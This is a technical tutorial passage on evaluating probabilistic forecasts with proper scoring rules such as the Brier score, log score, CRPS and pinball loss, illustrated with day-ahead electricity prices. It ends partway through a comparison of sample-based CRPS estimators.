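# Scoring probabilistic forecasts against outcomes, and why averages over many test periods matter more than single cases

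## What a probabilistic forecast is and how it meets an outcome

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for a quantity that is not yet known, such as tomorrow's temperature, next year's inflation or the price of electricity at 6 p.m. tomorrow. A point forecast gives a single number. Weather services issue probabilistic forecasts, the Bank of England publishes its inflation outlook in this form, and financial firms use them for the value of their portfolios. Judging how good the distributions were once the outcomes are known is called verification in meteorology. Its basic tool is the scoring rule, a formula that calculates a numerical score from one distribution and one outcome. Most recent literature treats the score as a penalty, so a lower score is better.

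### Twenty-four prices a day

Hourly electricity prices make a good running example, because every day brings new forecasts and new outcomes. Most short-term power trading in Europe goes through a daily auction, which Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) describe in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*. Sellers and buyers submit their bids before the auction closes on day d−1, and the auction then sets all 24 hourly prices for day d at once, usually around midday. A forecaster who wants to help a bidder must therefore issue 24 distributions before the close, one for each hour of the next day, and the 24 actual prices appear soon afterwards.

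The real European auction, which couples the national ones, moved from hourly to quarter-hourly prices for delivery from 1 October 2025, according to the NEMO Committee's *15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented* (2025), a press release from the power exchanges that run the auction. This raised the number of daily prices from 24 to 96. Ireland kept its old time unit for 2025, and most exchanges still offer hourly products, according to an information paper from SDAC (2025), the coupling scheme. The hourly auction is still simpler to follow.

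Suppose that, for the hour from 18:00 to 19:00, the forecaster issues a normal distribution with a mean of €80 per megawatt-hour and a standard deviation of €10. This predictive distribution has several equivalent descriptions. The cumulative distribution function F(y) gives the probability that the price is y or less, so F(80) is 0.5 and F(95) is 0.93. The density f(y) is the slope of F, or the probability per euro near y. It is 0.040 at €80, so under this forecast the price has about a 4% chance of being within 50 cents of €80. At €95 the density is 0.013. A quantile reverses F by giving the price for a chosen probability. The price has a 5% chance of being at or below the 5% quantile, which is about €63.60 here, and the 95% quantile is about €96.40. The central 90% prediction interval runs between these two quantiles and is roughly €33 wide.

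The outcome, or realisation, is the one price that occurs, say €95. A forecast case is a predictive distribution together with its outcome. The forecast origin is the time when the forecaster issues the distribution, and the horizon is how far ahead the forecast looks. With an origin at 11:00 on day d−1, the horizon ranges from 13 hours for the first delivery hour to 36 hours for the last. The test period is the period whose outcomes are used to score the forecast and were not used to build it. A one-year test period has 8,760 forecast cases but only 365 origins. The 24 prices for a day are published together, so the price for 18:00 can't be used to improve the forecast for 19:00.

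### One draw from a distribution that nobody sees

Suppose each hourly price is a random draw from a true distribution G, which reflects everything that anyone could have known at the forecast origin. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) use this set-up in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* and call a forecaster ideal if the predictive distribution F equals G every time. They add that in practice G "remains hypothetical". The evaluator has only F, which is a whole curve, and the observed price y, which is a single number.

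A price of €95 is compatible with the forecast above, but also with a normal distribution around €95 with a standard deviation of €5, or one around €110 with a standard deviation of €30. Someone can test a die by throwing it a thousand times and comparing the frequencies with the stated probabilities, but the price for 18:00 on 14 January occurs only once. The price for 18:00 on 15 January comes from a different G, because the weather, the demand and the available power stations are different.

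The evaluator therefore works only with pairs of forecasts and outcomes. The statistician Philip Dawid made this a principle, which Gneiting and colleagues adopt. The same test applies whether a forecast comes from a neural network, a regression or a trader's hunch.

The realised score S(F, y) is the penalty for issuing F when y occurred, and anyone can compute it once the price is out. The expected score S(F, G) is the mean of S(F, Y) when Y is drawn from G, so computing it would require knowing G, which is unseen. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses the same notation for both, so readers have to check whether the second argument is an outcome or a distribution.

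Power prices sometimes fall below zero. Suppose the true probability of a negative price in some hour is 0.3, and that forecaster A states 0.2 and forecaster B states 0.3. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the price is negative and 0 otherwise.

| | A states 0.2 | B states 0.3 | Score difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
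| Realised score, price not negative (70% of the time) | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Realised score, price negative (30% of the time) | 0.64 | 0.49 | +0.15 |
| Expected score | 0.22 | 0.21 | +0.01 |

B has the lower expected score, as the forecaster who reports the true probability always does when the score is proper. But A gets the better score in seven cases out of ten. B's expected advantage is 0.01, while their scores on any single case differ by at least 0.05.

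### Calibration and sharpness

Even though G can't be observed, a long run of forecast-outcome pairs can show whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the outcome. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen define calibration more generally in *Verification*, where a forecast is calibrated if the outcome is indistinguishable from a random draw from the predictive distribution.

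The usual check is to compute F(y), the forecast's cumulative distribution function evaluated at the outcome, for every case. Statisticians call this value the probability integral transform, or PIT. In the example above, it is F(95), or 0.93. An ideal forecaster's PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram with peaks at both ends often means that the distributions are too narrow, because too many prices fall in the tails. A hump in the middle means that they are too wide, and a slope suggests bias.

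Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so the evaluator can measure it before any prices are known, for instance by the average width of the 90% intervals. Sharp forecasts that are not calibrated are overconfident. Gneiting and colleagues constructed a simulation showing that even calibrated forecasts may be of little use if they are not sharp.

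They drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution 10,000 times. μ stands for the information available at that moment, which in the price example would be the wind forecast, the expected demand and so on. For each μ, they drew an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but mixes the right distribution half and half with a copy that is one unit too high or too low. The fourth forecaster, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, randomly issues a distribution that is half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or centred correctly but too wide.

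| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

The four forecasters have nearly the same coverage, and their PIT histograms all look flat, but their intervals differ in width. If one unit is €10, the ideal forecaster's interval is about €33 wide and the climatological forecaster's about €46. A bidder who receives the wider interval every day, windy or calm, has calibrated probabilities but no information specific to tomorrow.

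Hamill's case is more troubling because every one of those forecasts is wrong and the errors cancel over the run. A price model that forecasts too high on windy days and too low on calm ones could pass the same check. A flat PIT histogram is therefore necessary for an ideal forecaster but doesn't prove that the forecaster is ideal. Similar results can occur with real data. Gneiting and colleagues also compared three quite different methods on 5,136 forecasts of hourly wind speed at a wind farm in the north-western United States, and for all three, between 88.4% and 90.4% of outcomes fell within the 90% intervals.

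They recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, add that the forecaster does this on the basis of the available information. Proper scores combine the two properties in one number. In the simulation, both proper scores that Gneiting and colleagues computed ranked the four forecasters in the order shown in the table, with the ideal forecaster first and the climatological one last.

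### Stationary and nonstationary prices

All of this depends on long runs of cases, which are easiest to interpret if the process generating the outcomes stays the same. A process is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on the date, so any two stretches of days of the same length have the same statistical properties. Nonstationarity is change in the process over time.

The behaviour of electricity prices changes for many reasons. Demand and sunshine follow the seasons. Higher gas prices raise the cost of power from the gas-fired plants that often set the electricity price. An outage at a large power station can remove supply for weeks. Lago and colleagues note that the growing share of wind and solar power makes generation more volatile and prices harder to predict. The move to quarter-hours also changed the rules of the auction. A forecaster can build the calendar into a model and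 look up the gas price before the auction closes, but can do little to anticipate an outage that begins that afternoon, after the auction.

A process can be stationary even if the true distribution differs from case to case. In the simulation above, G moved at every step because μ did, but the rule for drawing μ never changed, so the outcomes had a stable long-run distribution, which the climatological forecaster issued. Gneiting and colleagues also give an example with no long-run distribution, in which the mean of G rises by one unit at every step. An ideal forecaster who follows the rise remains perfectly calibrated in the PIT sense, while a forecaster who relies on historical records falls further behind at each step. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, comparing average scores is still justified without stationarity, though what the average then measures needs to be defined carefully.

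### A short history

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was concerned that forecasters could choose their forecasts to suit the scoring system instead of the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability*, called this "hedging" and proposed a score that gave no reason to do it. For each occasion, the score adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, over all the categories. With two categories, this is twice the squared gap in the calculation about negative prices. In Brier's example of ten forecasts of rain or no rain, rain fell three times and the forecasts averaged 0.19. Stating a 30% chance every time, the best constant forecast in hindsight, would have averaged 0.42. Brier also saw that agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, now called calibration, is not enough, and that the most useful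 forecasts are those near 0 and 1, a property now called sharpness.

In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good introduced the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the computer scientist John McCarthy with first stating clearly, in 1956, what makes a score proper.

These early results mostly concerned events with a few categories, whereas a price can take any value. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, objected that rules such as the log score depend only on the density at exactly the observed value, not on how much probability lies close by. Suppose the price turns out to be €95 and two forecasters gave that value the same density. They get the same log score, even if one put the rest of the probability between €85 and €105 and the other put it above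 €300. Matheson and Winkler proposed scoring the forecast for the event that the outcome falls at or below a threshold, then integrating that score over all thresholds. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, comes from this construction, which they published in a journal as *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976).

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, treated forecasting as a sequence and named the approach "prequential", short for predictive sequential. A method issues a forecast, the outcome arrives, and the method may be updated with it before the next forecast. No observation contributes to its own forecast, which guards against the overly favorable results that come from testing a model on the data used to fit it. The daily auction fits this pattern, with 24 outcomes at each step.

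In 2007 Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave a complete mathematical description of proper scores for general kinds of outcome, and their paper became the standard reference. Like Matheson and Winkler before them, they gave better forecasts higher scores. Some papers do the reverse, so a reader moving between old and new papers should first check which convention each uses.

### The order of an evaluation

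A comparison of two price forecasters, A and B, goes through these steps:

1. Fix the task: which prices, from which forecast origin, at which horizons and with what information.
2. Choose a score that suits the form of the forecasts and the use that somebody will make of them.
3. Choose the test period, and keep its outcomes out of the building of both forecasts.
4. Compute the realised score of each forecaster on every forecast case.
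5. Average the scores over hours and days, and over markets if there are several.
6. Take the score difference, A minus B, on each case, and test whether its average lies further from zero than chance would explain.

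## Choosing a score for one forecast and one outcome

A bidder who pays for price forecasts can choose among many scoring rules. The basic requirement is that forecasters cannot expect a lower penalty by reporting something other than what they believe. Several common scores for power prices meet this requirement, but they weight errors differently and can rank the same two forecasters in opposite order.

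### Proper and strictly proper scores

Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow's 18:00 price follows the distribution G but issues F. The penalty they should expect is S(F, G). A score is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G.

The squared error of the forecast's mean shows why the stricter version matters. It is proper, because no other number has a lower expected squared error than the true mean. But a wide forecast N(50, 10²), a normal distribution with a mean of €50 and a standard deviation of €10, always gets the same squared error as a narrow forecast N(50, 5²), because their means are the same. A forecaster can therefore misstate the spread without getting a worse score.

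The Brier score for a yes-or-no event, such as a negative price, is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Let q be the true probability and p the stated one. The score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so its expected value is

E(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Multiplying out gives q − 2qp + p². The slope of this curve in p is 2(p − q), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is at p = q and nowhere else. Completing the square makes the same point:

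E(p) = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. With q = 0.3, the formula reproduces the expected scores of 0.22 and 0.21 from the earlier calculation about negative prices.

Using the absolute gap between p and the outcome instead of the squared gap breaks this property. The expected score becomes q + (1 − 2q)p, a straight line in p. For q = 0.3 the line slopes upwards, so someone who believes the chance is 30% gets the lowest expected penalty, 0.30, by saying 0%. The honest answer of 30% gives 0.42.

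### How forecasters can game an improper score

Dividing the squared error by the forecast variance seems a sensible way to score a price forecast, because a miss of €20 should count for less if the forecaster had warned that the price was very uncertain:

S(F, y) = (y − μ)² / σ²,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast. If the true distribution has mean m and standard deviation s, the expected score is

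(s² + (μ − m)²) / σ².

Since σ appears only in the denominator, a larger σ always lowers the penalty. If the true standard deviation is €10, a forecaster who states the correct mean and standard deviation expects a penalty of 1, and one who states the correct mean but a standard deviation of €100 expects 0.01. A forecaster who states €100 and also gets the mean wrong by €50 expects 0.26, which is still lower than the penalty for the correct forecast.

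Adding the logarithm of the variance fixes the problem. With the right mean, the expected value of ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ² is ln σ² + s²/σ², which is lowest at σ = s. In the example, the expected score is 5.61 for a forecast with the true standard deviation of €10 and 9.22 for one with €100. This is the simplest form of the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which Waghmare and Ziegel include in their review. It is proper but not strictly proper for distributions in general, because it uses only the mean and the variance.

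Other improper scores have the opposite fault. The predictive model choice criterion, a tool for comparing statistical models, adds the forecast variance to the squared error, so a forecaster gets the best score by stating a variance of zero. The linear score is the negative of the forecast density at the outcome, and it favours forecasts that are too concentrated.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the report version of their 2007 paper, showed how large this effect can be. They used 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead, each consisting of five runs of a weather model. The runs were typically too close together, so the forecasts were overconfident. Gneiting and Raftery turned each group of five into a normal distribution around its average, with a standard deviation of r times the spread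 of the runs, and looked for the r with the best average score. Under four proper scores, the best r was between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the forecasts. Under the linear score, it was 0.05, which removed nearly all the uncertainty and made the forecasts even more overconfident.

The linear score also misranked forecasters in a simulation from *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026). It gave the lowest average penalty to a forecaster who had the same information as the best one but issued the wrong distributions. The log score and the CRPS ranked the forecasters correctly.

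### The log score

The log score is S(F, y) = −ln f(y), where f is the density of the forecast. For a normal forecast, with z = (y − μ)/σ for the number of standard deviations between the price and the mean, it is

ln σ + ½ ln(2π) + z²/2.

The first term rises with the spread and the last falls with it, so overstating the spread has a cost.

If A's log score is 0.69 higher than B's, B gave the actual price twice the density that A did, since ln 2 is about 0.69. Over many hours, these differences add up to the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of how strongly data favour one model over another.

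The level of the score means little by itself, and it can be negative. Quoting prices in cents per kilowatt-hour instead of euros per megawatt-hour lowers every log score by 2.30, but this doesn't affect comparisons because both forecasters' scores change by the same amount. More generally, multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a term that depends only on the outcome leaves the best decisions unchanged, as *The geometry of proper scoring rules* explains.

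The log score depends only on the density at the actual price. Waghmare and Ziegel give a short proof that it is the only differentiable proper score with this property, apart from such rescalings. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that scores for scientific conclusions should have this property, because only the probability close to the true value should count. Atmospheric scientists disagreed and, like Matheson and Winkler, proposed scores that take account of distance from the outcome.

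### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS compares the whole cumulative distribution function with the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 for thresholds x below the actual price y and 1 otherwise. The squared gap at each threshold is the Brier score for the event that the price is x or less, and the integral adds up these scores, following Matheson and Winkler's construction. Forecasters minimise the expected score at each threshold by reporting their actual beliefs, so doing this also minimises the expected total.

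An equivalent formula uses expected distances:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between the forecast's draws and the actual price. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which gives the forecaster credit for stating some spread. Without that credit the score would be improper, because the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the median. This form also lets an evaluator estimate the CRPS from samples, which the next section covers.

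Because both terms are distances, the CRPS of a price forecast is in euros per megawatt-hour. For a point forecast the second term vanishes, leaving the ordinary absolute error, so the evaluator can compare point and probabilistic forecasts on one scale. For a normal forecast, the formula is

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

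### Pinball loss and the interval score

Some forecasters issue only a few quantiles. The pinball loss scores a forecast r of the quantile at level α:

- α(y − r) if the price y is at or above r,
- (1 − α)(r − y) if the price is below r.

The 95% quantile of the wide forecast N(50, 10²) is €66.45. If the price is €60, the loss is 0.05 × 6.45, or 0.32. If it is €80, the loss is 0.95 × 13.55, or 12.87. A price above the 95% quantile is supposed to be rare, so each euro above it adds 19 times as much to the loss as each euro below.

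The loss is proper because its expected value is smallest when r is the true α-quantile. Raising r slightly increases the loss by 1 − α per euro if the price is below r, which has probability G(r), and reduces it by α per euro otherwise. The expected change per euro is (1 − α)G(r) − α(1 − G(r)), or G(r) − α. This is zero when G(r) = α, which defines the quantile. For the median, the pinball loss is half the absolute error. Twice the average of the pinball loss over all levels between 0 and 1 is the CRPS.

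The interval score does the same job for a central prediction interval from l to u that should contain the price with probability 1 − α:

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u.

If the price falls inside the interval, the score is the interval's width. If it falls outside a 90% interval, each euro of the miss adds 20 to that width. The 90% interval of the wide forecast runs from €33.55 to €66.45, and that of the narrow forecast from €41.78 to €58.22. At a price of €50, the wide forecast scores 32.9 and the narrow one 16.4. At €80, the wide forecast scores 303.9 and the narrow one 452.0.

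To show why coverage and average width are not enough, Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose volatility changes at every step and made 100,000 forecasts of the 95% interval with each of three methods.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval from the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval at every step, from the long-run distribution | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
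| Interval with the smallest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The interval score ranks the true distribution first. The last method looks best on coverage and width alone, but it reduces width by shrinking the interval to a single point when volatility is highest, which is when a user most needs an interval.

### Two forecasts and three prices

The wide forecast N(50, 10²) and the narrow forecast N(50, 5²) show how the log score and the CRPS differ. If the price is €60, z = 1 for the wide forecast. The average distance between the forecast's draws and the price is 10 × (0.683 + 0.484), or €11.67. Half the average distance between two draws is 10/√π, or €5.64. The CRPS is the difference, €6.02. The log score is 2.30 + 0.92 + 0.50, or 3.72. The other entries are calculated the same way.

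| Actual price | CRPS, wide | CRPS, narrow | Log score, wide | Log score, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 3.22 | 2.53 |
| €60 | 6.02 | 7.26 | 3.72 | 4.53 |
| €80 | 24.37 | 27.18 | 7.72 | 20.53 |

Both scores rank the narrow forecast ahead at €50 and the wide one ahead at €60 and €80. They differ greatly in how heavily they penalize the narrow forecast at €80, which is six of its standard deviations from the mean. Its CRPS there is only 12% higher than the wide forecast's, while its log score is 2.7 times as high.

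One way to compare the penalties is to count how many hours with a price of exactly €50 offset the hour at €80. Each hour at €50 gives the narrow forecast an advantage of 1.17 in CRPS and 0.69 in log score, so offsetting the €80 hour takes three such hours under the CRPS and 19 under the log score.

The gap grows with the size of the miss. Far from the mean, the CRPS of a normal forecast is close to the absolute error minus σ/√π, so the narrow forecast's CRPS can exceed the wide one's by at most 5/√π, or €2.82, however extreme the price. The log score of a normal forecast grows with the square of the miss. If the price reached €300, the log scores would be about 316 for the wide forecast and 1,253 for the narrow one, and the narrow forecast would need about 1,350 hours at exactly €50 to make up the difference.

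The harsher penalty is arguably fair, because the narrow forecast gave a price of €80 almost no probability. But it also lets a handful of hours decide a comparison. Much of the harshness comes from the normal distribution's thin tails, so forecasters who expect price spikes can avoid it by issuing distributions with heavier tails.

### Entropy and divergence

A high expected score can mean that the forecaster was wrong or that the price was hard to predict. For any proper score, the expected score splits into these two parts:

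S(F, G) = H(G) + d(F, G).

The entropy H(G) = S(G, G) is the expected score of a forecaster who issues the true distribution. It measures the unavoidable difficulty of forecasting the outcome. The divergence d(F, G) = S(F, G) − H(G) is the extra expected penalty for issuing F when the truth is G. It is never negative if the score is proper, and if the score is strictly proper, it is zero only when F = G.

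Completing the square for the Brier score gave such a split, with entropy q(1 − q) and divergence (p − q)². For the log score, the entropy is Shannon entropy and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the true density to the forecast density. For the CRPS, the entropy is ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx and the divergence is ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

Suppose the true distribution is N(50, 10²). One forecaster halves the standard deviation and another doubles it.

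| Forecast | Expected CRPS (entropy + divergence) | Expected log score (entropy + divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| N(50, 10²), the truth | 5.64 + 0 = 5.64 | 3.72 + 0 = 3.72 |
| N(50, 5²), too narrow | 5.64 + 0.46 = 6.10 | 3.72 + 0.81 = 4.53 |
| N(50, 20²), too wide | 5.64 + 0.92 = 6.56 | 3.72 + 0.32 = 4.04 |

Most of each score is entropy, even for forecasters who get the spread wrong by a factor of two, so comparing scores from different hours can mislead. If the true standard deviation in a quiet night hour is €5, a forecaster who states €10 has an expected CRPS of 3.28, much better than the 5.64 of a perfect forecaster in the volatile hour above. When two forecasters predict the same hours, the entropy is the same for both and cancels from the expected score difference.

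Evaluators can't compute this split for a single hour because they don't know G. Over many hours, they can estimate a related split described by Waghmare and Ziegel, in which the average score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the entropy of the long-run distribution of outcomes, and discrimination is how far the forecasts' information, used correctly, lowers the average score below that entropy. Both the ideal and climatological forecasters in the earlier simulation have zero miscalibration. The climatological forecaster also has no discrimination, so its expected CRPS is €7.98 if one unit is €10. The ideal forecaster's discrimination is €2.34, so its expected CRPS is €5.64.

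### Why proper scores can disagree

In the table above, the narrow forecast has the better expected CRPS and the wide one has the better expected log score, so more data would not settle the disagreement. Both scores are strictly proper, which means each ranks the true distribution first in expectation. That property doesn't determine the ranking of two forecasts that are both wrong, and the two scores measure distance from the truth differently.

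Patton (2020) showed in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that all proper scores rank two forecasters the same way in the long run if three conditions hold: the forecasters' models are correct given their information, the models contain no estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything that the other knows. If any condition fails, the ranking can depend on the score. Price forecasters estimate their models from limited data and often buy different weather forecasts, so they rarely meet any of the conditions.

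To check that this could happen in realistic settings, Patton simulated 10,000 days of a series resembling stock returns, with changing volatility and a long left tail. One forecast was a normal distribution with its variance estimated from the last 100 days. The other was the distribution of those 100 days, which can capture the skew but is noisier. The normal forecast scored better under a CRPS that weighted both tails equally, but the other scored better when most of the weight was on the left tail.

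Scores can disagree even about simple point forecasts. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, compared point forecasts of a sine curve using a family of scores that raise the distances in the CRPS to a power β. One forecast was 0.1 too high everywhere. Another was exact except over a fifteenth of the range, where it was off by 2. At β = 0.2, the forecast with the rare large error ranked first of five. At β = 2, where the score is the squared error, it ranked fourth, and the forecast with the constant small error ranked first. A power trader faces the same choice between a model that is always €1 off and one that is exact for 14 hours and €20 off in the fifteenth.

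In Gneiting and Raftery's weather forecasts, the best widening factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. They attribute the higher factor to cases in which the five runs nearly coincided, where the log score penalized a miss very heavily unless the forecaster widened all the distributions.

### What should guide the choice

No score is right for every purpose, so *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) describes the choice as deciding which kind of imperfect forecast to prefer. The most important consideration is the decision the forecast will be used for. Any decision problem gives a score whose penalty is the loss from taking the action that would be best if the forecast were true. This score is proper because no forecast has a smaller expected loss than the true distribution.

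Suppose a solar farm can pay €25 to switch off for an hour, or keep running and lose €100 if the price is negative. It should switch off if the probability of a negative price is above 0.25. If the true probability is 0.3, a forecast of 0.2 leads it to keep running, with an expected loss of €30, and a forecast of 0.3 leads it to switch off and pay €25. If switching off cost €10 or €50, both forecasts would lead to the same action. Averaged over all switching costs from zero to €100, the worse forecast costs an extra €0.50, or 0.005 per euro at stake, which is half the 0.01 difference between the two expected Brier scores. The Brier score gives equal weight to every ratio of cost to loss, as Gneiting and Raftery explain. The log score gives more weight to ratios near 0 and 1, where decisions depend on telling a rare event from a very rare one.

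A buyer who needs a budget limit cares about a high quantile of the price. The narrow forecast's 99% quantile is €61.63, but under the true distribution N(50, 10²) the price would exceed it 12% of the time. The expected pinball loss at the 99% level is 0.72 for the narrow forecast and 0.47 for N(50, 20²). At the 75% level the losses are 3.37 and 3.78, so the narrow forecast does better. A buyer who mainly cares about extreme prices can also use a tail-weighted score, which the later section on rare outcomes covers.

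The form of the forecast limits which scores can be used. The log score needs a density, which a set of samples or a distribution with a lump of probability on one value doesn't have. The CRPS works for both kinds of forecast. Even with densities, forecasters can exploit the log score when outcomes are rounded. In a 2005 forecasting competition, it encouraged entrants to put very high, narrow peaks of density on the exact values that could occur. The same could happen in a power price competition, because auction prices come in whole cents.

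The CRPS is in the same units as the price, so a manager can understand a CRPS of €6 per megawatt-hour and compare it with the error of a point forecast. A log score of 3.7 means little unless you also have another forecaster's score. But the CRPS grows with the scale of the prices, so volatile hours count for more in its average. The section on combining scores covers this effect.

Evaluators should choose the score before they see any results. When forecasters are imperfect, someone who computes several proper scores can often find one on which their preferred model wins. Patton adds that forecasters should be told which score will be used, not just asked for "the distribution" or "the mean", because a forecaster with an imperfect model can adapt it to that score. But fitting a model to the evaluation score doesn't guarantee the best result on it. When Landsgesell and colleagues retrained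 TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, on different scores, the version trained on a given score was often not the best on that score.

Reporting additional scores is still useful if the main one is fixed in advance, because it shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of score. Patton compared point forecasts of US inflation using a range of loss functions that all have the mean as their best forecast. Whether the Survey of Professional Forecasters or a survey of households ranked higher depended on the loss function, although the differences were too small to rule out chance. Of two individual professional forecasters, one had a lower average loss than the other under every function Patton tried.

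## Scoring forecasts given as quantiles, samples or whole days

The formulas for a normal distribution assume that the forecaster supplies a whole curve. Most price models supply something else, such as 99 percentiles for each hour, a set of simulated prices, or simulated paths for the whole day. The CRPS or a related scoring rule can score all of these, but the result depends on how the evaluator computes it.

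### Quantiles and the missing factor of 2

Because the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels, an evaluator with M evenly spaced quantiles can approximate it:

CRPS ≈ (2/M) × (sum of the M pinball losses).

For the wide forecast N(50, 10²) and a price of €60, the exact CRPS is €6.02. The average pinball loss over the 99 percentiles is €3.04, and doubling it gives €6.08. This is six cents too high because the grid leaves out the outermost levels, where the loss is small.

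Some electricity studies report the average pinball loss as the CRPS without doubling it. *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues, 2022) does this for forecasts of German day-ahead prices over 554 test days up to the end of 2020. Its neural network produces the parameters of a distribution for each hour, either a normal or a Johnson's SU, a four-parameter family that allows for skew and heavy tails. The competing models produce 99 percentiles by quantile regression on point forecasts. The paper scores every model on the same 99 percentiles, which makes the comparison fair, but the published values are about half the true CRPS.

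| Forecaster | Published "CRPS" | Doubled | Mean absolute error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (recent prices plus past errors) | 3.585 | 7.170 | 9.336 |
| Linear model with quantile regression | 1.575 | 3.150 | 4.161 |
| Point neural network with quantile regression | 1.399 | 2.798 | 3.668 |
| Distributional network, normal | 1.348 | 2.696 | 3.670 |
| Distributional network, Johnson's SU | 1.299 | 2.598 | 3.564 |

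You can spot the missing factor from the last column. An ideal forecaster's expected CRPS is at least half the expected absolute error of the median, and for normal distributions it is 71% of that error. The published values are 36% to 38% of the absolute error, and the doubled values are 73% to 77%.

The factor of 2 doesn't affect rankings or percentage improvements within a study, but it matters when comparing studies, since a model that scores 1.5 in one paper may be worse than a model that scores 2.8 in another. *Multivariate Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2023) also leaves out the 2, while *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) includes it. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) uses a third convention for its forecasts of demand and of wind and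 solar output. It adds up the pinball losses over 201 quantiles, which gives a total roughly 100 times the CRPS.

The score also depends on the range of the grid. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), a study of the British day-ahead market, uses eleven quantiles from 5% to 95% and describes the result as only an approximation to the CRPS. Two forecasts with the same eleven quantiles get the same score even if one puts its top 5% of probability just above the 95% quantile and the other spreads it up to €1,000. The study also reports the loss at each quantile, to show whether models differ in the centre or towards the tails.

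### Samples and the fair correction

Other models simulate prices. Suppose a forecaster supplies three simulated prices for one hour, €40, €50 and €70, and the actual price is €60. The simplest approach is to treat the three values as the whole forecast, each with probability one third, and put them into the distance form of the CRPS. For m samples x₁, …, xₘ this gives the plain estimator:

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

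The samples are €20, €10 and €10 from the actual price, an average of €13.33. The double sum covers nine ordered pairs. Three pair a sample with itself and contribute zero, and the differences in the other six add up to €120. Half the average difference over all nine pairs is €6.67, so the plain estimate is 13.33 − 6.67 ≈ €6.67.

The fair estimator leaves out the self-pairs and divides by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m². The second term becomes 120/12, or €10, and the estimate falls to €3.33.

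The self-pairs cause a bias because their distance is always zero, while two independent draws from a continuous distribution are never the same. Let Δ be the expected distance between two independent draws. The CRPS subtracts ½Δ for spread, but the plain estimator subtracts on average only (m − 1)/m of that, so its average is too high by Δ/(2m). The fair estimator is unbiased. For the wide forecast, Δ is €11.28, and the bias is €1.88 with three samples, €0.11 with 50 and about half a cent with 1,000.

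*Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) points out that giving both forecasters the same number of samples doesn't solve the problem, because the bias grows with the forecast's spread. Suppose the true distribution is N(50, 10²), and one forecaster draws four samples from it while the other draws four from the narrower N(50, 5²).

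| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected plain estimate, 4 samples | Expected fair estimate, 4 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(50, 10²), the truth | 5.64 | 7.05 | 5.64 |
| N(50, 5²), too narrow | 6.10 | 6.80 | 6.10 |

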